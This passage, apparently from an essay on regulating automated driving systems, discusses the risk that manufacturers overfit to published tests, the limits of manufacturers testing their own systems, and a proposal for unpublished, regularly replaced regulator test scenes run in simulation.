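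There is a good technical reason not to write specific tests into law. If a regulation specified ten scenes with a dummy on a motorway, manufacturers would train on those ten scenes, and a pass would soon show little about how the car handles others. A fixed list would also become outdated, as older data sets did when electric scooters appeared.

Flexibility has a drawback, because the manufacturer chooses the claims, runs the tests and writes the argument. A team that believes its detector works has little reason to look for a background on which it fails, and a reviewer who sees only the finished document may not notice that nobody looked. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, raises a different concern in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*: a car's technical ability to drive doesn't ensure that an ordinary owner will know how to use the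 system safely. It wants regulators to keep the system's limits and liability clear.

Too much testing can also do harm. Kalra and Paddock warn that if a test wrongly fails a car that is safer than human drivers, people will keep dying in crashes the car would have avoided. They recommend pilot schemes and regulations that change on a planned schedule as evidence accumulates. That makes sense for risks that show up quickly in crash data, but a failure that appears once in thousands of motorway encounters could go unnoticed throughout a pilot, particularly one confined to city streets.

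Regulators could require a type of test without publishing its contents. Manufacturers would have to measure by law how detection changes when only the surroundings change, and the authority would keep its own unpublished set of scenes. It would have to replace them regularly, because every result it returned would reveal a little about them. The testing would take far less time than driving 275 million miles. At 3,000 simulated encounters of 10 seconds each, testing one place takes about 8 hours of simulated driving. It would be harder to get each manufacturer's software to run in the authority's simulator, and to show that the simulator is realistic enough for a failure there to indicate a failure on the road.
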